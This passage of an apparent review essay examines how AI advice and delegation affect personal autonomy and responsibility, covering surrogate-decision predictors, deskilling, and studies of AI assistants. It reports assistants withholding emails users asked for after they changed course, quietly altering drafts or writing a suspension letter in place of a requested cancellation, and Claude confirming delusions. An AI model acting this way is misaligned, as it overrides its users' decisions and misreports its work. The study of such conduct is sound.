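Even a perfect predictor would settle only the factual question. Annoni (2024), in *Should artificial intelligence guide surrogate decisions in healthcare?*, argues that acting on its prediction would not respect the patient's autonomy, because autonomy involves more than getting the treatment she prefers. Suppose a doctor secretly gives a competent patient a placebo, reasonably assuming she would approve. This plainly fails to respect her autonomy, but Annoni argues that if matching a patient's presumed values were enough in S's case, it would be enough here too. Annoni still sees a use for predictors, since using them might honour a patient's identity and make the decision easier for her family to bear.

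Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, reply that respect takes different forms in different circumstances. A competent patient's own choice comes first, and deceiving her undermines it. Since S cannot choose, they argue that using the values she held when she could is more respectful than relying on other people's view of her best interests. They add that if only specific, present consent counted, advance directives would not respect autonomy either.

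This answers the placebo argument. But it gives a reason to respect someone who used to govern herself, and does not make the new decision hers. S gave her doctors no order they could follow, and she authorised nobody to work out what her order would have been.

It is also hard to decide what the P4 should predict. Earp and colleagues agree with a critic, Schwan, that it should aim for the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if she would in fact have chosen another. On this view, if a morbid fear of needles always made her refuse injections, doctors should not withhold them now that she is unconscious. That is humane, but doctors would have had to accept her refusal while she was competent. Someone also has to distinguish her fears from her values. The patient with bowel disease is the best person to say whether her fear of surgery is a phobia or a considered dislike of risk.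 A P4 would recommend the operation if it classed the fear as a phobia, but not if it classed it as a considered dislike of risk.

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2025), fifteen people trained an AI agent to speak for them in medical decisions if they could no longer speak for themselves. Over five rounds of scenarios, nine of them changed at least one stated preference. One participant drastically lowered the settings for how much pain and cost to accept after concluding that resuscitation would be a burden. Preferences about lifestyle stayed stable, while those about the goals of care, pain and cost changed more. Some of these people seem to have been making up their minds as they trained the agent, so a prediction based on their old emails might have missed what they came to think.

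Other writers have suggested that a P4 could draft an advance directive for a person to correct and sign, which would turn a prediction about her into a decision by her. She could also authorise the predictor to decide whatever the directive does not cover. That would be delegation in the full sense, but it would take effect just when she could no longer revoke it or notice that it had gone wrong. She would therefore have to name someone, perhaps her husband, with the power to end the predictor's authority, and tell him what would count as a reason to do so.

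## Does deciding with AI leave people more or less able to govern themselves?

A person who takes advice from an AI system, or lets one act for her, stays in charge only if she can notice when it goes wrong and still knows what she wants. Buijsman and colleagues describe three ways working with AI could weaken these abilities. She may follow bad output because nothing signals that the system has failed, and she may lose skills, or never acquire them, because the system does the work for her. Both threaten the competence condition of autonomy. Her values may also shift without her noticing, which threatens the authenticity condition.

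### When nothing signals a failure

Many tools show when they are failing. A radiologist can see when a patient is not holding her breath and pause the scan, and pilots memorize what to do when each warning light comes on. AI systems usually lack such signals, and a language model can produce a false figure as fluently as a true one. Buijsman and colleagues argue that this lack undermines metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking, which people need to judge when to rely on a tool and when to check it.

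People who decide with AI can rely on it too much or too little. Over-reliance means following an AI system's output when it is wrong and one's own judgement would have been better, while under-reliance means ignoring output that is right. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews evidence of both among doctors. In a randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, hardly more than the 74% of doctors without it, although the model alone scored 92%. In other experiments, doctors reading scans became much less accurate when the AI system made a wrong suggestion or missed a cancer. Bad advice from a language model misled even doctors who had trained in AI literacy.

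Those doctors were answering questions that had a correct answer. A decision that depends on a person's values may not have one, but an AI system can still fail to carry it out. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, tested whether people would notice such a failure. The 360 participants, all American adults, imagined that they had invested $10,000 in a startup, and wrote a letter with an AI assistant urging others to invest. Sixteen days later in the story, the lead investor had pulled out most of his money. Every participant chose to withdraw completely and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter.

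Yang had scripted the assistant's replies. When 60 of the participants asked for a letter cancelling the investment, the assistant wrote one that only suspended it, and didn't tell them so. They could read the whole letter in the chat, ask for changes or decide not to send it. Forty-five of them (75%) sent it unchanged, seven had it corrected and sent a cancellation, and eight sent nothing. In a comparison group whose assistant wrote the cancellation letter as asked, 88% sent it. People who received the wrong letter did not rate the assistant as more inclined to question their decision than people who received the right one did.

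It is unclear how many of the 45 were over-relying. When Yang asked them afterwards what they wanted, 34 said suspension. Those 34 may have changed their minds when they read the letter, or adjusted their stated aim to fit what they had just done. The other 11 still wanted to cancel, so they had sent a letter that contradicted their decision. These 11 are the clearest cases of over-reliance and make up 18% of the group. People with real money at stake might read more carefully, but they would also be dealing with longer documents and an assistant that had usually been right.

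### Losing a skill, or never learning it

Deskilling means losing a skill, or never acquiring it, because a machine does the work instead. The most discussed evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the search. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* compared how 19 Polish endoscopists performed without AI before and after their centres began using it routinely. Across 1,443 unassisted procedures, the share in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

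A fall of that size would matter to patients, but the study's design cannot show that AI caused it. The researchers did not randomly assign some doctors to work without AI throughout, so a change in the patients, the workload or something else at the centres over the same months may have caused the fall. Sánchez therefore treats the result as a hypothesis to test.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 procedures by 13 Norwegian endoscopists. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of procedures in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

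| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while the software was on. After adjusting for differences between the patients in each phase, Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting improvement, and no deskilling in either group. Before that adjustment, the inexperienced doctors seemed to keep some of their gain once the software was off, but their patients in that last phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, so there were probably more polyps to find.

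This is reassuring, but it does not refute the Polish result. The margin of error for the experienced doctors is wide enough to allow a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, almost as large as the one in Poland, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) were more hopeful, concluding in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that doctors who learn with AI do better colonoscopies later. But the study looked back at the records of only six endoscopists.

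Students may come to depend on AI that supplies ideas as well as pointing things out. Buijsman and colleagues describe an experiment by Darvishi and colleagues (2024) in which an AI tool prompted students as they reviewed one another's work. With the prompts, students made concrete, relevant suggestions. When the researchers removed the tool, the students wrote shorter, more generic comments, and the system flagged more of them as needing revision. Buijsman and colleagues hesitate to call this deskilling because the study did not look at long-term effects. But they think it shows a risk that people will produce good feedback with AI without learning to do it alone.

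People can also lose confidence in a skill they still have. Buijsman and colleagues cite studies in which doctors became less sure of their diagnoses after relying on decision-support software. Someone who doubts her judgement is less likely to reject bad advice, so she gets less practice, which could weaken her judgement further. This spiral is plausible, but nobody has followed people long enough to show that it happens.

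### Beliefs, values and actions in 1.5 million conversations

A person may keep all her skills and still come to act on beliefs or values that an AI system has distorted. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from 12 to 19 December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements do not reflect her own values, or her actions do not fit those values.

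They illustrate these with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince her that the land is scrub when endangered species live there. It might leave her factual beliefs unchanged but pressure her, without her realising it, into ranking economic needs above nature. Or she might keep her beliefs and values but, being short of time, ask it to write a public comment, which then misstates her position. The last case fits their definition, which concerns what happens to a person, but it isn't deskilling, because she can still write a comment of her own.

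Transcripts rarely show what someone's values are, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment *potential*, or whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to distortion. They compare this to a doctor, who could disempower a patient by controlling her access to medicines and shaping how she understands her illness. Whether that happens depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers her interest.

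One version of Claude screened out conversations where distortion was unlikely, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger version rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each kind of distortion. To protect privacy, software then grouped similar conversations and summarised the groups. More than 95% of the ratings checked against human ratings were within one level of them. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because it counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreeing. The rates of severe distortion are therefore best treated as rough estimates.

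| Kind of distortion | What counted as severe potential | Rate of severe potential | Conversations with signs of actual distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information | 1 in 1,300 | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | The user systematically hands over moral judgement | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | 0.018% |

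The researchers looked for signs of actual distortion, such as a user's regret or an action based on a false belief, in conversations with moderate as well as severe potential for distortion. This is why actual distortion of actions looks about as common as severe potential for it.

The problem is most common in conversations about personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with about 5% of those on health and on society and culture, and less than 1% of those on software development, the most common use. Severe cases are rare, but the researchers calculate that among 100 million chatbot conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

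In some of these conversations, Claude told users that strangers really were following them, with replies like "CONFIRMED". In others it called someone's partner "toxic", or wrote complete romantic messages and specified how many hours to wait before sending them. Anthropic emphasises in its summary of the study that users were not passively manipulated. They asked "am I wrong?" or "write this for me", and usually accepted the answer. They were giving up their judgement voluntarily, without the assistant having to override it.

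In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down, those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when users showed signs, often including regret, that they had acted against their values. Some had sent a message Claude had drafted and then said "it wasn't me". But users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave higher ratings than average.

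Companies that train AI systems on people's approval face a problem, because a misled user may be especially satisfied. Sharma and colleagues tested the kind of model used in such training to predict which responses people will prefer. They wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt Claude into disempowering replies, and used the model to choose among Claude's answers. This did not change the rate of disempowering replies much, so training of this kind might not make the problem worse, but it cannot be expected to remove it.

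A rater can find potential for harm in a conversation that harmed no one. Suppose the patient with bowel disease asks her assistant whether it would be selfish to refuse the operation, and accepts its answer. A rater might find potential for a distorted value judgement, even if the patient had already reached the same view and went on to discuss it with her husband. Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to someone is not in itself disempowering. The study also does not compare Claude with other sources of advice, so it cannot show whether friends or horoscopes distort people's judgement more often than Claude does.

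The figures for actual distortion, however, are probably too low. The researchers analysed each conversation separately, and many people who regret following an assistant's advice never tell it so. This method would also miss a slow change in someone's values over a year, so finding no actual distortion of value judgements is weak evidence that none occurred. Among the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The increase could reflect changes in the models, the users, or which users leave ratings.

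### Shifts that people do not notice

Unlike the Claude study, an experiment can show that an AI system changed people's opinions. In one experiment that Buijsman and colleagues discuss, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that favoured one side. Their posts took that side more often than a control group's did, and so did the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. Only 10% noticed the slant when it matched their existing opinion, and 30% when it went against it.

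A biased AI system can also affect people's decisions after they stop using it. In an experiment by Vicente and Matute (2023), people who classified medical images with a biased AI system made more errors than people who worked alone, and they continued to make more errors after the system was removed.

Buijsman and colleagues think such shifts can make a person's values inauthentic, because she cannot judge whether a change fits who she is unless she can become aware of it. The experiments support only part of this argument. An opinion about social media is not a deep value, and people who overlooked the assistant's slant might still have recognised, if asked, that their own view had changed. People also absorb values from parents and friends without noticing, and later examine some of them. The same slant in millions of conversations seems more troubling, because a person who consulted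 her friends might find that they had all picked it up too.

An assistant with a memory can also influence people by holding them to what they used to want. Yang had six AI models discuss the removal of a senior employee with a simulated executive for ten rounds. The executive then changed course without explanation and asked for an email or announcement putting the new decision into effect. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in only 4 of 45 runs, usually asking for reasons instead, while GPT-5.5 wrote it every time. Yang also tested five of the models without the earlier conversation, and they wrote all 130 requested texts, so their resistance came from that conversation rather than from an objection to the decision.

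Some of the interference was hidden. Of the 197 texts the models did supply, 71 contained changes nobody had asked for, such as an added apology. In another scenario, a founder decided against selling shares to the public and asked for an email telling the board. Of 90 responses, only 9 carried out the decision, while 45 withheld the email and 36 announced a pause or delay instead. Newer models have replaced the ones in this study and may behave differently.

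If someone argues for one plan all evening and then demands the opposite, a good friend might ask why. On Bratman's account, asking could even help her govern herself by reminding her of her plans. Quietly rewriting her email does not help her in this way, because she cannot weigh an objection she has not seen, but it can still change her mind. In Yang's experiment with human participants, 43% of those whose assistant had obeyed them said at the end that they would rather suspend the investment than cancel it, compared with 70% of those who had received the wrong letter. The 43% suggests that many participants were not firmly committed to cancelling, but the letter probably caused the difference between the groups.

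An assistant can also shape what people want by acting before they do. In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) argue that AI systems increasingly anticipate, or "intercept", people's initiatives. They hold that preferences form partly through acting and dealing with others, rather than being fixed beforehand, so an assistant that correctly predicts what someone would like may deprive her of the activity through which she would have come to want something else. They warn that the system may confine her to her existing tastes, because people with stable tastes are easier to predict. Or, if its makers have optimised it to keep her engaged, it may keep prompting new desires in her until one holds her attention.

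Suppose the patient's assistant learns that she usually cancels dinner when she is exhausted, so on those days it drafts an apology before she has thought about whether to go. She might well have written each apology herself. But by autumn she has cancelled more often than she would have without the drafts, and she no longer finds out which evenings she could have enjoyed. Her record now makes it look as if she prefers rest to company, partly because of the drafts. If she had told the assistant to book the operation once she was cancelling in more than four weeks out of twelve, the drafts could lead it to book the operation sooner.

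Schiller and colleagues, drawing on Frankfurt's account, question whether people can fully own plans that a system made for them. On that account they can, as long as they endorse the plans. The doubt is stronger on a historical account such as Christman's, where autonomy depends on how a person came to want what she wants. It remains speculative, since the paper offers no data. It also applies much less to some initiatives than to others, because people don't need to work out everything for themselves, such as when to leave for the station.

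### People who feel more capable

Many people who use AI every day say it has given them more control over their lives. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 51 daily users in New York, Berlin and Singapore in 2025. The participants kept video diaries, and the researchers then interviewed them for about two hours in their homes or offices, often reviewing their recent AI chats with them. The researchers use "agency" to mean the ability to take meaningful action that shapes the world, which is broader than the sense of agency that psychologists measure for a single act.

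Participants described gains in getting tasks done, thinking clearly, handling emotions, dealing with other people and, less often, dealing with institutions. Koh, a father in Singapore, knew nothing about support for children with autism when his son needed it. A chatbot helped him learn what to ask, and he can now judge whether clinicians are worth listening to. "I no longer feel that I'm out of control," he said.

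Errors did little to discourage people from using chatbots. Rhonda, a business owner, relied on one to prepare a presentation for investors. After repeated messages that the work was nearly done, it failed ten hours before the meeting. She kept using it because it had also helped her recognise spiritual abuse and leave a religious cult. Beacock and colleagues conclude that people like her judge a chatbot less by its reliability than by how capable it makes them feel. If so, people may not become more careful even when they notice a chatbot's failures.

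People with the least stable lives gained the most. Angela had several jobs, had recently lost a parent and felt estranged from her friends. She called her chatbot her "big sister" and credited it with reversing her prediabetes and helping her leave her partner and get an abusive manager fired. People with little confidence in their own judgement had more mixed experiences. Lila, convinced that whatever ChatGPT wrote was better than anything she could write, kept revising work emails with it and then blamed herself for the wasted time. A few participants who already felt in control of their lives reported no gain.

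These are accounts of how people felt, and Beacock and colleagues did not check whether the chatbots had caused the results that participants credited to them. They deliberately recruited enthusiastic adopters, so people who had tried AI and found it useless or harmful are missing. Google, which sells a chatbot, funded the study and employs several of its authors. Despite their enthusiasm, many participants feared becoming dependent, and most were sceptical about what AI would do to society.

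### Can the gains and the losses both be real?

The gains people report and the losses studies measure often concern different abilities. Participants in the ethnography described what they could do with a chatbot, while deskilling studies test what people can do without one. Koh's ability to question his son's clinicians is a real gain, even if he would lose some of it without the chatbot. A person can also gain in one area and lose in another. Travis, an American in the ethnography, was relieved that AI made him better at data analysis, but he caught himself about to ask a chatbot for a simple sum and told himself that he was "getting dumb".

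Sometimes, however, people who feel better able to govern their lives are mistaken. Imagine another parent, convinced by a chatbot that her son's clinicians are conspiring against him. Like Koh, she might say that she finally understands what is going on and no longer feels helpless. In Sharma and colleagues' data, users who had adopted false beliefs still approved of their conversations. We could not tell from the two parents' feelings which of them was better able to govern their own life. We would have to find out whether their beliefs were true and whether they would still listen to someone who disagreed.

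Gains and risks may also fall on the same people. Sharma and colleagues found severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300, and disempowerment potential became more common as vulnerability increased. Angela had few people to turn to and told her chatbot about her grief, health and relationships. She was probably more exposed to bad advice than someone who used a chatbot only to proofread. But it would be unfair to compare the help she got with that of a wise friend or a good therapist if her alternative was no help at all.

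Whether losing a skill matters to self-government depends on what the skill was for. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. That person is no less able to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on that judgement. By this standard, an endoscopist who misses more adenomas is worse at an important job, and perhaps less able to tell when the software is wrong, but has no less control over her own life. Colonoscopy studies therefore provide some of the best measurements of deskilling but don't measure the kind that matters most to self-government.

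The patient needs other abilities. She has to notice what bothers her, imagine living with each outcome, hear an objection without giving in to it, and decide when to stop relying on the assistant. If the assistant calculates her risks for her, she loses little as long as she understands the result. But if she can no longer tell without the assistant whether exhaustion or letting friends down troubles her more, she cannot correct it when it is wrong about her. None of the studies described here measured whether abilities like these decline with AI use.

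### Which remedies work?

Buijsman and colleagues propose designing the way people work with AI to protect people's competence and values. Their best-supported suggestion is to give the person and the system separate, complementary roles, instead of making the person check the system's work. One study they cite found that consultants did 23% worse at solving problems when a language model wrote the first draft of their report. Drivers of self-driving cars react more slowly the more they trust the car. Their reactions do not slow down when they still do the driving and the car only guides them with small changes in the pedal and steering wheel.

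The strongest evidence for a planned division of work comes from breast screening. In a Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews, researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their scans read with AI support or by two radiologists, the standard method. AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. The trial did not test whether radiologists kept their skills. A personal decision is also harder to divide. A patient might write down what matters to her before she sees an AI assistant's summary of it, much as Sánchez suggests that doctors form their own hypotheses before consulting a system, but that idea is untested.

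Less evidence supports warning people that an AI system may be wrong. Buijsman and colleagues report that common techniques for explaining an AI system's output have not improved people's decisions in experiments. They prefer to give people specific reasons to doubt an output. For example, a system called NarxCare estimates whether patients who ask for opioids might be addicted, and it counts painkillers that they bought for their pets. A second program could point out the vet's prescriptions. Software can also warn users when a case is very unlike the data that the system learned from. Buijsman and colleagues expect such warnings to help, but acknowledge that evidence is still lacking.

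Yang suggests that assistants that carry out decisions should give a similar warning when a draft departs from what the user asked for, by saying so outside the draft and getting her approval. That would probably have helped the people who sent the wrong letter. But the assistant has to recognise the departure, and it would give no warning if it had misunderstood the instruction.

Deliberate friction slows people down so that they think. Yang cites a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, which found that prompting people to examine an AI system's advice can reduce over-reliance. But friction can also keep people from acting. In Yang's own experiment, when the assistant questioned the decision to cancel, or asked permission to give its opinion before writing the letter, the share of participants who sent a letter fell from 88% to between 47% and 61%. It is unclear whether those who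 sent nothing had changed their minds or had just been put off. Every letter sent was a cancellation because the script supplied no other kind, so the experiment did not show that friction protects people from a bad draft. The patient might welcome such a pause before surgery but would not want one before every email.

Practising without AI is already routine in some professions. Pilots, among others, must regularly show that they can still do the work themselves. Buijsman and colleagues know of no results on whether this would help people who use AI. The Norwegian endoscopists went back to working unaided, but the researchers were measuring their skill, not trying to restore it. For personal decisions, practice could mean making some choices without the assistant and then comparing them with its advice.

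To protect people's values, Buijsman and colleagues also want systems to adapt to each user, so that the user isn't always the one adapting. This conflicts with Yang's findings and with Schiller and colleagues' argument. The better an assistant fits a person's past values, the more it may resist or pre-empt a change in them. To avoid this, it would have to treat its picture of her as provisional and follow her present instruction when it conflicts with that picture, unless she had asked to be held to an earlier instruction.

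Anthropic recommends safeguards that follow a user across many conversations, since a pattern of dependence may not show up in any single message. A company that watched for such patterns would have to keep a closer record of people's private lives. Anthropic also recommends teaching users to recognise when they are giving up their judgement. This has limits too, because in one trial erroneous advice misled doctors who had been trained in AI literacy. All the doctors in the trial had the training, so it doesn't show how much worse they would have done without it.

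In *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, Koralus (2025) proposes changing what assistants are for, in response to a dilemma. People who refuse AI's help may find modern life too complicated to act effectively, while those who accept it may let the way the system frames choices set their priorities, which Koralus calls "autocomplete for life". Governments already steer people with "nudges", such as enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out. An AI agent could nudge people in nearly every decision, and by presenting the world through its own model, it could stop them from learning what the model leaves out.

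Koralus wants AI agents to work like Socrates, or a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure a student considers the main questions without pressing an answer on her. If a question leads someone to change her mind by her own judgement, the new view is hers, whoever asked the question. The aim is a judgement that would stay the same whichever relevant questions she considered. Suppose a hungry customer in a hurry would normally order fish and vegetables from a good restaurant nearby. A banner showing what is most popular today makes her afraid of missing out, so she orders that instead. The banner has led her away from her own judgement, because she would not stand by the choice on reflection.

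This fits with scaffolding, and it would let the patient change her values instead of only acting on old ones. But questions can also steer her. An agent that asked ten questions about bad weeks and one about complications would steer her towards surgery without recommending it. Koralus recognises that a manipulator can look like a philosopher, and answers that the agent must itself seek the truth and must draw its questions from communities of people who do the same. The patient would have trouble checking whether the agent met either condition. She may also want a straight answer on a bad day, and users' approval of the scripted messages in the Claude study suggests that many people would choose an assistant that gave them one.

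The proposal is untested. Koralus points to a study in which dialogues with an AI system durably weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, but those dialogues were designed to argue people out of a belief, which a Socratic agent is not supposed to do. A fair test would have one group use a Socratic agent and another use an ordinary assistant, then give both groups questions that neither system had chosen and compare how well their decisions held up.

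## Who is responsible for a decision made with an AI system?

Suppose the patient with bowel disease chooses the operation and suffers the lasting complication. Her assistant had told her that this happens to about 2 patients in 100, but for someone with her history the risk was nearer 8 in 100. The mistake dates from the night the company replaced the assistant's underlying model. A manager there had skipped the usual test of the new model's medical figures to meet a deadline. The hospital had recommended the assistant to her, and her surgeon read its summary of her questions but never asked her what she thought the risk was. The choice may still have been hers, since people can act for themselves on false beliefs, but she will want to know who is responsible for what happened to her.

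### The responsibility gap

*Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* (Coeckelbergh, 2019) applies to AI two conditions for blame that go back to Aristotle. A person must have acted voluntarily and with enough control over what she did (the control condition), and she must have known what she was doing (the knowledge condition). Aristotle thought people could be ignorant of several things, including the instrument they are using. The surgeon was ignorant of his instrument if he didn't know that the assistant's summaries left out figures, but that would excuse him only if he had no good reason to check.

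In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn open a responsibility gap, in which a harm seems to call for blame but no one meets the conditions for it. When an ordinary machine hurts someone, we can usually blame its operator for misusing it or its maker for a fault. A learning machine changes how it works as it takes in data, so perhaps neither of them could have predicted or controlled what it did. Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, sets out this kind of argument roughly as follows:

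1. Only moral agents can be responsible, and current AI systems are not moral agents.
2. A moral agent is responsible for a harm only if she had control over it and could foresee it.
3. When an AI system acts on its own, it deprives people of that control or foresight.
4. So when it does harm, nobody is responsible.

Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. He argued that the programmers cannot fully predict what the weapon will do, that the commander's orders do not fully determine it, and that punishing a machine that cannot suffer is pointless. Coeckelbergh adds that some systems, such as software that trades shares or intercepts missiles, act too fast for anyone to step in.

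It is doubtful that the third premise excuses the people involved. Nyholm (2017) observes in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* that someone who uses a machine he knows to be dangerous and random is responsible for the injuries it causes, because he chose to use it. A company that releases a new model to patients without being able to predict its answers about surgery is in a similar position. Nyholm concludes that a responsibility gap could arise only if the machine were an agent in some stronger sense, acting independently of the people around it.

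### Partners and instruments

Nyholm denies that today's machines act independently in this way. An automated car pursues a goal, follows traffic rules and defers to whoever can stop it or take over. It cannot understand criticism of its driving, or respond by defending or changing what it does. A small child is in much the same position. A child who plays with her toys while her parents watch is acting on her own. But if her father tells her to rake leaves and checks that she does it his way, Nyholm says the two of them are collaborating, even if she does most of the work.

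Nyholm's main example is a bank robbery. An adult plans and supervises it, while a child carries the gun and does nearly everything. They act together, but the adult is responsible. He thinks people relate to automated cars and military robots as the adult relates to the child, so we should ask which of the people involved is the responsible senior partner.

Car makers have given different answers. In 2016 a man died when his Tesla hit a truck while on autopilot, and Tesla said that the customer is "always in control and responsible". The same year, one of Google's test cars hit a bus, and Google accepted some of the responsibility. Nyholm thinks either answer can be right, depending on who supervises the car. He suggests asking who can start or stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to watch how it behaves, and who understands roughly how it works. Ownership and people's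 roles matter too.

In the case of the patient's assistant, these questions have different answers. She could have stopped using it at any time, but the company decided how it presented risks. Only the company could easily have seen that the assistant was giving many people the same wrong figure. Nyholm describes a car owner who sets the destination while the manufacturer determines how the car gets there. Similarly, the patient set the aim of living with fewer bad weeks, while the company determined how the assistant estimated her risks. The company therefore seems mainly responsible for the wrong figure.

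Nyholm concedes that there could be a real responsibility gap if people lost control of a machine and could not stop or update it. His reply to Matthias therefore depends on people actually supervising the machine, and a company can call someone a supervisor without giving that person the means to supervise it.

Köhler agrees that AI systems act under supervision but denies that this makes them partners. On Bratman's account of shared intention, each party must intend that they act together. A car can take a passenger home without either of them intending that they drive home together, because the car only has to reach the destination and the passenger only has to use the car. On Gilbert's account, partners owe each other something, so the car could not be a partner because only a moral agent can owe anyone anything.

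Köhler thinks we can explain who is responsible for what an AI system does by treating the system as an instrument, even if it is also a simple agent. People have long used dogs and horses this way. Someone who sells a police dog must train it properly, make sure that a handler can control it and warn buyers of the risks. The handler must keep it away from bystanders and not use it where it is likely to hurt the wrong person. Designers have much more control over an AI system than breeders have over a dog, so Köhler holds designers to stricter standards.

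This account also deals with unpredictability. If nobody can predict what a system will do and it could do serious harm, using it is reckless, and whoever uses it is responsible. If a system is reliable but not perfect, its users accept a small risk, as they do with other tools. When someone is harmed even though the risk was low and everyone took proper care, Köhler calls it an accident. We are right to blame nobody for it, so there is no responsibility gap.

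The instrument account needs fewer assumptions, because we can accept it without settling whether an assistant can share an intention with anybody. The comparison with dogs also helps explain what went wrong for the patient. A breeder cannot retrain a handler's dog without the handler knowing, but the company did something like that to her assistant, and so took on a duty to check the result.

Köhler's category of accidents is less satisfactory when one system serves many people. Suppose a million patients use the assistant, and the company's careful tests show that it will seriously mislead 1 in 10,000 of them. Each of those 100 cases may look like an accident to the doctor who deals with it. But the company knew roughly how many there would be and decided that the benefits outweighed the harm. That decision may have been right, and perhaps nobody deserves blame for it, but the 100 patients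 could still reasonably ask someone to justify it to them.

### Causing, being to blame, answering and paying

Coeckelbergh argues that people affected by a decision are entitled to reasons for it. Responsibility involves both the person who acts and the people she answers to. A judge might give a defendant a longer sentence because software rated him likely to reoffend, yet be unable to explain the rating. She fails as an agent, because in a sense she does not know what she is doing, and also fails the defendant, because she cannot give him reasons for the sentence. A technical explanation from the software is useful only if it helps a person explain the decision.

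Coeckelbergh does not ask a surgeon to trace a wrong figure through a neural network, which no surgeon could be expected to do. People usually explain things by picking out what the other person needs to know rather than giving a complete causal history. A doctor can responsibly prescribe a drug that nobody fully understands if she can give the evidence that it works. Similarly, the surgeon would have to explain why the hospital relied on the assistant, what checks it made and why those checks missed the error.

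Being answerable for a harm is different from causing it, deserving blame for it or owing compensation for it. Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues, in *Moral Responsibility in Complex Hybrid Intelligence Systems*, likewise separate causal, moral and legal responsibility. In the patient's case, different parties bear these kinds of responsibility.

| Kind of responsibility | What it asks | Who has it here |
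|---|---|---|
| Causal | What contributed to the harm? | The company, the hospital, the surgeon, the patient's own choice and the assistant |
| Blameworthiness | Who did wrong, with enough control and knowledge? | The manager who skipped the test, and perhaps the surgeon |
| Answerability | Who owes her an explanation? | The surgeon, the hospital and the company |
| Liability | Who must compensate her by law? | Possibly the company, the hospital or both, depending on the country |

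The assistant is responsible only in the sense that it helped cause the harm. If the hospital had assured the surgeon that it checked every figure, he might be blameless, but he would still have to explain to the patient what happened. A hospital can be liable for an employee's mistake even if its directors could not have prevented it. The patient chose the operation but is not to blame for its result. She may owe her husband an explanation for her choice, though he has no grounds for reproaching her.

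Responsibility for a shared decision also need not divide into fractions that add up to one. In Douer and Meyer's causal measure, the more the machine contributes, the less responsibility the human has, but blame is not divided this way. If the surgeon was careless too, the manager is no less to blame for skipping the test. When two nurses each fail to check a patient's allergies, neither is only half negligent. If everyone took proper care, nobody is to blame, even though the patient suffers the same harm.

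An injured person cannot recover the same loss twice, so the shares of compensation have to add up to a fixed total. Many legal systems let the injured person claim the full amount from any one of those liable, and leave them to settle their shares among themselves. A hospital might end up paying 30% of the damages, but this would not show that its staff were 30% to blame.

AI therefore leaves too many people responsible at least as often as it leaves no one responsible. Coeckelbergh points to the "many hands" behind any AI system, and to the "many things", such as sensors and older software, that can fail in combination. People who collected data years ago may have contributed without knowing how anyone would use it. Some of those involved also have an interest in playing down their part. The patient's company holds the records that would show when the figure changed, so she may be unable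 to prove what happened unless someone can make the company produce them.

Lyreskog and colleagues think the usual accounts of collective responsibility fit such cases badly. These accounts mostly require people to know they belong to a group, intend an outcome as that group and contribute to it. The company's engineers have never heard of the patient, and nobody intended her complication. Lyreskog and colleagues propose a relational approach, which focuses on what people owe one another and gives more weight to responsibility for the future than to blame for the past. The company must correct the figure, and the hospital must find other patients who received it.

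Those duties are urgent, and arguing about blame could delay them. But someone must also answer for what has already happened, even when blame would serve no purpose. Otherwise, the assistant might improve for future patients without anyone telling this patient what went wrong.

On another view, an AI system can have responsibilities of its own. *Delegating Responsibilities to Intelligent Autonomous Systems* (Dodig-Crnkovic, Basti and Holstein, 2025) follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett in treating responsibility as a social role that encourages good behaviour. It holds that AI systems can share this role without free will or consciousness, although ultimate responsibility stays with people. Saying that the assistant is "responsible for" giving accurate figures is harmless if this only describes its job. But when the assistant does the job badly, it cannot compensate anybody, and the company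 has to decide whether to retrain it. A company that gives the assistant a responsibility therefore has a duty to make sure the assistant can fulfil it.

### Moral crumple zones

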